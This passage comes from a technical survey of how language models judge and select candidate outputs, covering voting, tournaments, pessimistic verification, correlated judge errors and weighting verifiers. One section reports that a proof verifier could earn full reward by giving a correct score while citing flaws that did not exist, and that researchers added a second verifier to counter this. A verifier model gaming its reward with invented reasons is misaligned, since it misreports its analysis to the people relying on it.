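Here x is the task and y the candidate. The sums run over C criteria, K repetitions and G score tokens, p is the probability the model gives to token v_g, and φ turns that token into a number. The scale has 20 levels, with letters as the tokens. Kwok and colleagues measured how often a successful run got a higher score than a failed run at the same task:

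| What increases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Score tokens in the average, from 1 to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Repetitions, from 1 to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Criteria, from 1 to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains can't simply be added together. The first two tests end at almost the same accuracy, probably because both finish with 20 tokens and 16 repetitions. Each gain is also small compared with the remaining error. Even with three criteria, the verifier fails to rank the successful run higher in more than one in five comparisons.

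Part of the advantage of expected scores comes from how the tests treat ties. Outsiders cannot see GPT-5.5's token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had it write the reasoning and passed that to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. With one evaluation, expected scores raised accuracy from 74.9% to 80.1%. But the test counted ties as failures, and GPT-5.5's own scores tied in 10.9% of comparisons. Breaking ties by coin toss would have worked about as well as using expected scores, giving about 80.3% with one evaluation and 81.6% with 16, where expected scores gave 81.2%.

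Ties mattered on one database task that Kwok and colleagues examined closely, in which an agent had to speed up a query without changing its output. The successful agent checked its result against the original database, while the failed one checked against a modified copy. In 100 evaluations using discrete scores on a five-point scale, the judge preferred the successful run 12 times and tied the two runs 88 times. Breaking the ties by coin toss would give about 56 correct choices. Expected scores gave 69 on the same scale and 77 on a 20-point scale. However, the 20-point expected scores favored the failed run in the other 23 evaluations, which the discrete scores never did. A system that could ask for help when scores tie might therefore do better to keep the ties.

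Other studies also disagree about how much the probabilities help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution consistently beat the most likely score. Dadkhahi and colleagues left token probabilities out because their judges put almost all the probability on one verdict after writing out their reasoning. The number of options may explain the difference, since their judges chose among three verdicts and a 20-point scale leaves more room for uncertainty.

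### Separate criteria

Repeating a judgment can't correct it if the judge checks the wrong thing every time. Kwok and colleagues therefore judged an agent's success on three separate criteria: whether it met all the requirements, whether its output had the right format, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. No single criterion was more than 76.4% accurate, but averaging their scores gave 78.3% accuracy.

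*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* shows that putting all the criteria into one prompt, which saves money, can make judges perform worse when the material is long. The coding records averaged 49,400 tokens, and asking about four or five criteria at once lowered every judge's score, in one case by 35 points. With research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, the effects were smaller and mixed.

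Averaging scores across criteria can hide a failure on an essential one. An agent that scores 20 for format, 20 for clean logs and 2 for meeting the requirements has a mean of 14, which looks respectable even though the work doesn't meet the requirements. Setting a minimum score for the essential criterion would catch this failure.

### Pairwise tournaments

An 8 in one call may not mean the same as an 8 in another. Showing the judge two candidates in the same prompt reduces this problem, because it scores both against the same background. LLM-as-a-Verifier rescales the two scores to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference into a share of a win:

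P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

The scores can differ by at most 1, so a candidate can get at most 0.73 of a win from a single comparison. The candidate with the highest average share wins.

Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates. Kwok and colleagues reduce this with a pivot tournament:

1. Place the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. This takes N comparisons, and each candidate appears once in each position, which offsets position bias.
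2. Choose the k candidates with the best averages as pivots.
3. Compare every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.

The total is

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

With 20 candidates and three pivots, the formula gives 74 comparisons, but the software runs slightly fewer because it skips pairs it has already compared. The method saves few comparisons when the pool is small. With five candidates and two pivots, the formula gives 12, but only ten different pairs exist.

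In a test with 20 runs per task, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing among the runs with a one-pivot tournament raised this to 65.8%, using 2,570 comparisons over the whole benchmark. Nine pivots reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons, and comparing every pair reached 67.4% with 13,111. Comparing every pair therefore took about 10,500 more comparisons than using one pivot and added only 1.6 points.

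The method used to turn comparisons into a ranking seems to matter even less. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) compared three methods on sets of 50 items, from counting wins to fitting a statistical model of each item's strength. All three were about equally accurate, and accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the comparisons. A trained scorer can avoid comparisons altogether. The one in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scores 16 candidates together in 0.006 seconds, while a language model that reads them and picks one takes about 130 seconds.

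### How much of the gap the full method closes

Kwok and colleagues combined all of these steps to choose among five runs by GPT-5.5 on each Terminal-Bench task. The percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of tasks:

| Terminal-Bench V2 | Success rate | Tasks out of 89 |
|---|---|---|
| One run, on average | 83.1% | 74 |
| Run chosen by LLM-as-a-Verifier | 86.5% | 77 |
| Ideal choice among the same five runs | 92.1% | 82 |
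| Ideal choice among runs from the whole public leaderboard | 98.9% | 88 |

The method solved three more tasks, out of a possible eight. Each comparison involved three criteria and eight repetitions, so the method needed up to 240 evaluations per task. The 98.9% figure is a less suitable target, because it draws on runs by many systems. Of the 12.4 points between the method's result and that figure, better selection among GPT-5.5's five runs could recover 5.6. The other 6.8 would require candidates from outside those runs.

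On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the method chose among three attempts, one from each of three models. The models averaged 76.1%, the method scored 78.2%, and an ideal choice would have scored 84.4%. The best of the three models scored 76.8%, so the method gained 1.4 points over using that model alone.

### Rejecting on any objection

A majority vote is the wrong rule when a judge's main weakness is missing errors. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct proofs and 60% of wrong ones, whose flaws are subtle. Assume also that its judgments are independent and that 30% of the policy's proofs are correct.

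| Rule | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 68% | 39% |
| Reject if two or more of five object | 98% | 34% | 55% |
| Reject if any of five objects | 77% | 8% | 81% |

The majority rule increases the false acceptance rate, as in the earlier example of a lenient judge. Rejecting a proof on any objection raises both acceptance rates to the fifth power. The lower rate shrinks much faster, so the ceiling doubles even though the rule rejects almost a quarter of the correct proofs.

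*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with rejecting a proof if any check finds an error, using problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Majority voting barely changed the results, while rejecting on any objection improved them steadily as checks were added. The best version of the stricter method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With up to seven checks by GPT-5-mini on 300 proofs, the true acceptance rate fell from 92% to 86%, and the false acceptance rate fell from about 32% to 16%.

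Seven independent repeats of the original check would have accepted almost no flawed proofs and only 57% of correct ones. Both acceptance rates actually changed much less, so the judge evidently overlooks some of the same flaws and accepts some of the same sound arguments each time.

Some of the apparent harm came from mistakes in the benchmark. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof labelled correct. In ten cases it had found a critical error that the human graders had missed, in six it had found a minor error, and in four its objection was nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The rule therefore suits a judge whose objections are usually sound, and with a weaker judge it mostly adds false alarms.

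The stricter rule also helped when the policy used the objections to revise its work. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points unaided, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that examines the parts, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 whole-proof checks.

The number of checks can control how strict a verifier is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if every run accepts it, and varies the number of runs. More runs miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms. A strict setting makes sense when new candidates are easy to produce and a wrong submission has serious consequences. When there are only a few candidates, or one took days to produce, rejecting good work may be the greater loss.

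### Checking the objections

A second judge can keep most of the strictness while removing many false alarms. In the two-program example, it would read the fifth judgment and decide whether program A crashes on an empty input. The second judge tests the specific flaw that the first one reported, whereas DeepSeek-GRM's filter predicts whether a judgment ranked the responses correctly.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Their first verifier lists a proof's flaws, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. They initially rewarded it only for matching the scores of human experts. A verifier could then earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score but citing a flaw that did not exist.

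To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier on those grades to check whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second one's rating, so that a correct score with invented reasons received little reward. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings, so some of the rise may come from the first verifier learning to write what the second rates highly. Since accuracy did not change, the benefit lies in the reasons, which matter most when another model will use them to repair the proof.

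Shao and colleagues used both verifiers to label new proofs without human graders:

1. The first verifier analyses the proof n times.
2. The second verifier checks each analysis that reports a flaw m times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the proof gets a 1. The system discards any other case or sends it to an expert.

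This works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. The earlier judge objects to 5% of correct proofs and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose a second verifier confirms 20% of the false objections and 90% of the real ones. Rejecting a proof if any of five judgments produces a confirmed objection then raises the acceptance rate from 77% to 95% for correct proofs, and only from 8% to 11% for wrong ones.

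For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. They revised the best proofs to fix the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. For every problem it solved fully, the proof had passed all 64 checks. But a single model had written, checked and revised the proofs, so the checks would have missed any flaw that this model could not recognise.

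## When repeated judgments share the same mistake

The usual argument for voting assumes independent votes, and 64 checks by the same model are not independent. The argument comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, about an odd number of voters choosing between two answers. The theorem assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that one voter's error gives no information about the others. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below it. This is why nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reached about 90% in the earlier example, and 25 of them would reach about 98%.

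### Why a vote can improve and then get worse

Real judges are less accurate on some items than on others. For example, a judge might be right with probability 0.9 per call on 70% of items and 0.3 on the rest.

| Calls | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 74.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 72.9% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 1.8% | 70.5% |
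| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy is highest with three calls. After that, accuracy on the hard items keeps falling, while the easy items have little left to gain. Applied to the average accuracy of 72%, Condorcet's formula predicts 92% for nine calls, which is almost 20 points too high.

Going from one call to three changes the accuracy on an item by

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

In the example, three calls gain 7.2 points on each easy item and lose 8.4 on each hard one, so they beat a single call as long as fewer than 46% of the items are hard. With unlimited calls, voting gains 10 points on each easy item and loses 30 on each hard one, so it beats a single call only if fewer than 25% are hard. In the example 30% are hard, so voting helps with a few calls and hurts with many.

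As the number of calls grows, the accuracy of a majority vote between two verdicts approaches the share of items on which the judge is right more than half the time. A developer can estimate this share from the repeat-judgment test described earlier.

The calls in the example are independent once the item is fixed. Their errors are still correlated across items, because a wrong verdict suggests that the item is hard, so the next verdict on it is more likely to be wrong too.

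### The effective number of votes

If the errors of k votes have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The statistician Leslie Kish devised this formula for surveys. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as uncertain as the average of the k correlated votes. That number is k if φ is 0 and 1 if φ is 1. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ. For the judge in the example, φ is 0.375, so nine calls are equivalent to 2.25 independent votes, and more calls can't raise that number above about 2.7.

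In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of different models avoids the problem. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Three of the tests used datasets with 100 human labels per item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. A fourth test used pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each test had 1,000 items.

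| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The prediction in the last row comes from a simulation in which each judge had the same error rates as its real counterpart but voted independently of the others. These error rates were measured separately for each correct label and for three levels of human disagreement. The real panel fell 7 to 22 points short of this prediction. It was also clearly worse than its best member on three of the four tests, and its 0.2-point lead on the fourth, MNLI, is too small to be meaningful.

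On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.391. The first five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. Independent judges with the same error rates would be wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

Choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same developer to an average of 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned before answering, it fell to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

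Changing how the votes were combined closed little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges that err independently. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also tried Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%, so Kohli left it out of the headline figure.

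By the paper's own figures, giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed between 33% and 46% of the gap on SNLI, AlphaNLI and RewardBench. That is a weighting scheme, so the result contradicts the paper's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around correlated votes. Weighting by accuracy does so little partly because the weights barely differ. On MNLI, the judges' accuracies range only from 64% to 72%, so the best judge's vote counts for little more than the worst's.

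The effective number of votes is also a poor guide to how many calls to make, because it measures only how much random variation remains in the average vote. In the invented example, it rises from 1.7 with three calls to 2.25 with nine, while accuracy falls from 74.5% to 72.9%.

### Disputed labels and the best member

Some of the shared "errors" on these datasets are on items that divided the human annotators. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most, and the top two labels tied on some items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the most disputed third. On average, 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. If 45 people say "neutral" and 40 say "contradiction", nine judges who all answer "contradiction" count as nine correlated errors, though their reading may be as reasonable as that of the 45 who said "neutral".

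Disputed labels can't fully explain the correlation between the judges' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes, and on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, they were worth 1.99. But the 22-point shortfall on MNLI probably overstates how much this correlation hurts accuracy on tasks with definite answers. The shortfall on RewardBench was 6.8 points, although the panel's higher accuracy there also left less room for a shortfall.

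Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people, because the simulated panels drew their votes from the same 100 labels that defined the right answer.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Finding the best judge requires labelled items, and the best judge varied by dataset. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel, so a developer who has no labelled data and would otherwise pick a judge at random has good reason to use a panel. With a few hundred labelled items, picking the best judge may be both cheaper and more accurate.

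### When extra calls let in more wrong candidates

The same arithmetic affects best-of-N. Iyengar asks when a majority of k judge calls lowers the precision ceiling, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Let T₁ and F₁ be the acceptance rates for correct and wrong candidates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates with a majority of k. The ceiling falls exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

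In words, voting hurts if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. A rise in false acceptances alone is not enough, as an example from Iyengar's paper shows. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. Among the wrong ones, 60% fool the judge on three calls out of four and the rest on one call in twenty. One call accepts 47% of wrong candidates and a very large vote accepts 60%. The effect on the ceiling depends on the correct candidates:

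| How the judge treats correct candidates | Ceiling with one call | Ceiling with unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts 90% of them, never accepts the other 10% | 56% | 50% |
| Accepts each of them on 60% of calls | 46% | 53% |

In the first row, voting doesn't change the acceptance rate for correct candidates because the judge gives each one the same verdict every time. In the second row, the judge accepts each correct candidate more than half the time, so voting raises their acceptance rate from 60% to 100%. This gain outweighs the extra false acceptances.

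Iyengar then measured both kinds of change on real judgments. The candidates were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to questions from MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each call went to one of eight judge models, chosen at random.

| Going from one call to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
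| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Average ceiling over tasks | 71.7% and 71.8%, no real change | from 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Final accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

The gain on GPQA was largest with 64 candidates and smallest with four. On MATH-500, nine calls lowered the ceiling for 61% of the tasks. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge would probably accept such an answer, and a majority vote is certain to.

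With one pair of acceptance rates for all GPQA questions, Iyengar's formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points at 64 candidates, twice the actual gain. It predicted 4.6 points when it used each pilot question's own candidates and verdicts instead.

### Evidence that combining verifiers works

Several papers report much larger benefits from combining verifiers than the nine-judge study suggests. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) uses "aspect verifiers", which are ordinary language models with different instructions. They differ in the underlying model (Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o-mini), in what they check, and in how they check it, for example step by step or by testing edge cases. Each verifier approves or rejects each candidate, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

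In one of their examples, five verifiers examine a wrong solution to a math problem. One approves it without working through the steps. Another, told to check unit conversions, finds no units and approves it too. The other three find the mistake. The two failures have different causes, so they are less likely to recur together than two failures of the same prompt.

Lifshitz and colleagues compared their method with a majority vote over 16 candidate answers per question, using eight generator models and four benchmarks. Their method won 25 of the 32 comparisons, tied one and lost six. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 66.0% with their method, 59.0% with the majority vote and 61.7% with a reward model. GPT-4o, the strongest generator, did no better with their method than with a majority vote on any of the four benchmarks, perhaps because the verifiers were weaker than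 the model they were checking. The test sets had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Lifshitz and colleagues gave each verifier an equal vote, but for each benchmark they kept only the set of verifiers that did best on 64 to 100 labelled questions. Leaving a verifier out gives it a weight of zero, so this selection partly replaced the weighting used in other methods.

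*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* retested the approach using a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, for all the verifiers. The approach scored 81.3% on MATH-500 and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, while a majority vote over the answers scored 83.0% and 74.4%. The retest was not an exact replication, but we would expect this result if one model makes many of the same mistakes however its prompt is worded.

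The same paper's method, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and judges with unequal weights. *FUSE* reran Weaver's code and compared it with a new method that needs no labels. In the table, the first two rows use 100 candidates per question and the last two use 50. The best single verifier is the one with the highest average accuracy on correct and wrong candidates.

| Questions and policy | Random pick | Best single verifier | Equal weights | Weaver | FUSE | Perfect choice |
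|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 98.6% |
| Olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% | about 100% |

On GPQA, the FUSE weights achieved 63% of the possible gain over a random pick. They also beat the best single verifier in nine of ten tests with Llama models, the opposite of the nine-judge result.

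In Iyengar's comparison, Weaver's combined score, as its developers had released it, reached only about 43% on GPQA, no better than a random pick. The rerun in *FUSE* gave 66.4%. The released scores may differ from those the code now produces, but neither paper resolves the conflict.

### How to weight verifiers without an answer key

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. Its acceptance triples the odds that a candidate is correct, and its rejection divides them by seven. Acceptance by a verifier with rates of 60% and 50% multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the verifiers' errors are independent, multiplying these factors gives the best possible combined score, whereas an equal vote gives both verifiers the same weight.

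The difficulty is to find the rates without knowing which candidates are correct. Weaver infers them from how often verifiers agree. If errors are independent, two verifiers can agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness. Let d be a verifier's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate, and π the share of candidates that are correct. The covariance of two verifiers' verdicts, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then

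C₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂

With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknowns, so one can solve for each d:

d₁² = C₁₂C₁₃ / (π(1 − π)C₂₃)

If π is 0.5 and the three covariances are C₁₂ = 0.06, C₁₃ = 0.03 and C₂₃ = 0.02, the verifiers' d values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

This calculation goes wrong when verifiers share mistakes. Suppose the first two verifiers also make mistakes on the same candidates, which raises C₁₂ to 0.09. The estimates become 0.73, 0.49 and 0.16. Because the method counts shared errors as evidence of skill, it gives the first two verifiers more weight and the third, which errs independently, less.

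Weaver reduces the problem by preparing the verifiers first. It uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate π and to convert each reward model's scores into accept-or-reject decisions. It also drops verifiers that accept or reject almost everything, which raised its accuracy on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7% in the developers' own tests.

*FUSE* starts from the same equations but measures how badly the independence assumption fails. If any three verifiers err independently, the ratio of their three-way covariance to the covariance of two of them depends only on the third, so it stays the same when the other two are replaced. The method calculates how much this ratio varies, which needs no labels, and adjusts each verifier's cut-off between accepting and rejecting to minimize the variation. It then estimates the rates and fits the weights.

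An older method that assumes independence instead of making this adjustment did worse than equal weights in seven of the ten tests with Llama models. Labels can still help. With every answer to 5% of the questions labelled, logistic regression reached 69.3% on GPQA and 96.2% on MATH-500 for the 70-billion-parameter policy, above both Weaver and the FUSE weights. It did worse on four of the five benchmarks with an 8-billion-parameter policy.

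### Why the results differ

The verifiers in Weaver's collection vary far more in quality than Kohli's judges. In the larger collection, the best and worst verifiers differed in accuracy by about 29 points, so weighting them well could help much more than it could with Kohli's judges. The collection also mixes general chat models with reward models trained on different data for different purposes, while Kohli gave nine chat models the same prompt.

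The tasks also differ. In the nine-judge study, a vote had to decide each item correctly on its own. Weaver and *FUSE* only had to rank one correct answer above the wrong ones, often with dozens of correct answers in the pool. If a shared mistake makes every verifier too lenient, a vote will accept a wrong candidate judged on its own, but a correct answer will still rank first if the correct candidates score even higher.

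Correlated errors explain much of the difference between the results on the two harder tests in *FUSE*. On the olympiad problems, the nine verifiers were similar in accuracy and their errors were close to independent. Weighting them equally beat the best single verifier by about four points. Condorcet's jury theorem would also predict a gain, though not one of that size. On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the strongest verifiers, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, tended to give high scores to the same candidates, whether right or wrong. Equal weights did worse than a random pick, and even the FUSE weights achieved less than 5% of the possible gain, beating the best single verifier by about five questions out of 649.

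Low correlation between scores isn't always a sign of diversity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* presents its average correlation of 0.02 to 0.04 as one, but useful verifiers should agree to some extent because they all respond to correctness. If half the candidates are correct, two verifiers that each accept 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones have a correlation of 0.25 even when their errors are independent. An average near zero may therefore mean that many of the verifiers are poor. It can also hide strong positive and negative correlations that cancel out, which *FUSE* found among the reward models in the same data. A developer should measure correlation separately for correct and wrong candidates, or compare errors as Kohli did.

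Weaver combined up to 15 verifiers, adding the most accurate first. The combination beat the best single verifier by up to 8.5%, but later additions helped less, even with good weights, because the verifiers shared biases on hard questions. Running one verifier several times helped less than adding different ones.

### Mistakes the judge shares with the policy

A judge can also make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares answers. If it makes the same mistake as the model, it reaches the same wrong answer and marks the model's answer correct because the two match.

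Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts each correct answer on 90% of calls. It also accepts a wrong answer on 90% of calls if it shares the misconception behind it, and on 20% of calls otherwise. The precision ceiling then depends mainly on how many misconceptions the two models share:

| Share of the policy's mistakes that the judge also makes | One call | Majority of nine | Unlimited calls |
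|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| One tenth | 83% | 93% | 94% |

One call to the judge in the second row is more useful than any number of calls to the judge in the first, because voting removes occasional errors but not errors that a judge repeats across calls.

The extreme case is a model that checks its own work. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* had Llama 3.3 70B check its own 100 answers to each question, using prompts that asked it to restate each solution as a formal argument and look for errors. The selected answers were correct 78.1% of the time on MATH-500 and 69.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 78.0% and 69.9% when the first answer was submitted without checking.

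Self-checking sometimes works. Lifshitz and colleagues report that a policy can improve even when all its aspect verifiers run on the same model as the policy. A model can recognise some of the errors it makes, especially careless ones, and prompting it to look for a particular kind of error may help. The gain depends on what share of the policy's mistakes are slips rather than misconceptions.

Using a judge from another developer is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence. Some wrong MATH-500 answers from a Llama model fooled most of Iyengar's eight judges, though only three of the judges were built on Llama. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, who found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

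People sometimes label a small sample and use it to correct statistically for a judge's bias on a larger one. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A labelled pilot can show whether another judge would help. The developer runs the new judge on the wrong candidates that the current judge accepts and the correct ones it rejects. A judge with lower overall accuracy may still be the better addition if it gets these candidates right. Picking judges by overall accuracy can even reduce the panel's variety. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

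## Dividing a budget between candidates and checks

Every extra judge call uses computation that could have produced another candidate. With a fixed budget, a developer can draw more candidates, take some of them from a second model, check each one more often, or accept fewer of them. More candidates help only while coverage is still rising, and a second model helps only if it solves tasks that the first one fails. Checking more often and accepting fewer candidates are for systems that already produce correct candidates but fail to pick them. Repeated checks average out errors that vary from call to call. A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong candidates, but it also rejects more correct ones.

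### How strict to be

Moving the threshold is the cheapest of these changes, because the verifier has already produced the scores. Suppose again that the policy is right 30% of the time. At a lenient threshold, the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. At a strict one, it accepts 60% and 5%. The success formula from the section on testing verifiers gives:

| Candidates | No verifier | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
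|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 30% | 58% | 52% |
| 8 | 30% | 65% | 72% |
| 16 | 30% | 66% | 82% |

The strict threshold starts to outperform the lenient one at six candidates. With four candidates, the strict threshold rejects all of them 38% of the time, compared with 12% for the lenient one. With 16, at least one candidate nearly always passes, so the precision ceiling matters most. That ceiling is 84% for the strict threshold and 66% for the lenient one.

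Iyengar found the same pattern in real software repairs. A judge estimated the probability that each attempted repair of a SWE-bench Verified issue was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting only repairs rated at least 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs. Iyengar's planner, described below, selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

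These figures count an empty submission as a failure. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, filtering a single attempt can still be worthwhile. If any answer is better than none, the system can submit a rejected candidate at random when the verifier accepts nothing. In the example with four candidates, this raises the strict threshold's success rate from 52% to 58%, level with the lenient threshold. The system can also drop the threshold and submit the highest-scoring candidate. On SWE-bench Verified, with two or more attempts, this beat every threshold Iyengar tried.

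### Solving against checking

A judge that writes out its reasoning can cost more than the solution it is checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the total cost when the same model does both jobs as

C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks on each, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to check mathematics solutions and allowed each check twice the length of a solution, so λ was 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each then cost as much as 520 unchecked solutions.

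Choosing by these checks beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions, and matched it with a quarter as many. But when the computation used for the checks was included, the majority vote did better at small budgets. Checking needed eight times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best score by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed four times as much computation to match the vote on AIME 2025, and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

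Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so checking became worthwhile only once generating more solutions brought little benefit. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may appear in only a few solutions and lose the vote. On AIME 2024, checking almost doubled the score from voting but took 256 times as much computation.

A system also needs fewer checks when the checks are better. An untrained version of the same judge needed up to 16 times as much computation to match the trained version's accuracy. Training or choosing a better judge may therefore save more computation than any change in how a system divides its budget.

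Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best division at each budget. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

A budget ten times as large should therefore pay for 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Each pair adds up to roughly 1, as expected when checks make up most of the cost, because the cost is then nearly proportional to S × V. Solutions should grow faster than checks, and this finding is more useful than the exact exponents, which come from 128 mathematics problems and don't determine how many solutions and checks to start with on another task.

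Developers can also spend the checking budget on proposing specific errors and validating each one, instead of on repeated verdicts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared this method with voting over 1 to 64 judgments. With a limit on how many correct solutions either method could reject, proposing and validating errors caught at least as many wrong solutions as voting did at every budget tested. However, each result used the best settings for that budget, and the error-proposing method had more settings to choose from, which may have inflated its results.

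### Cheap scores

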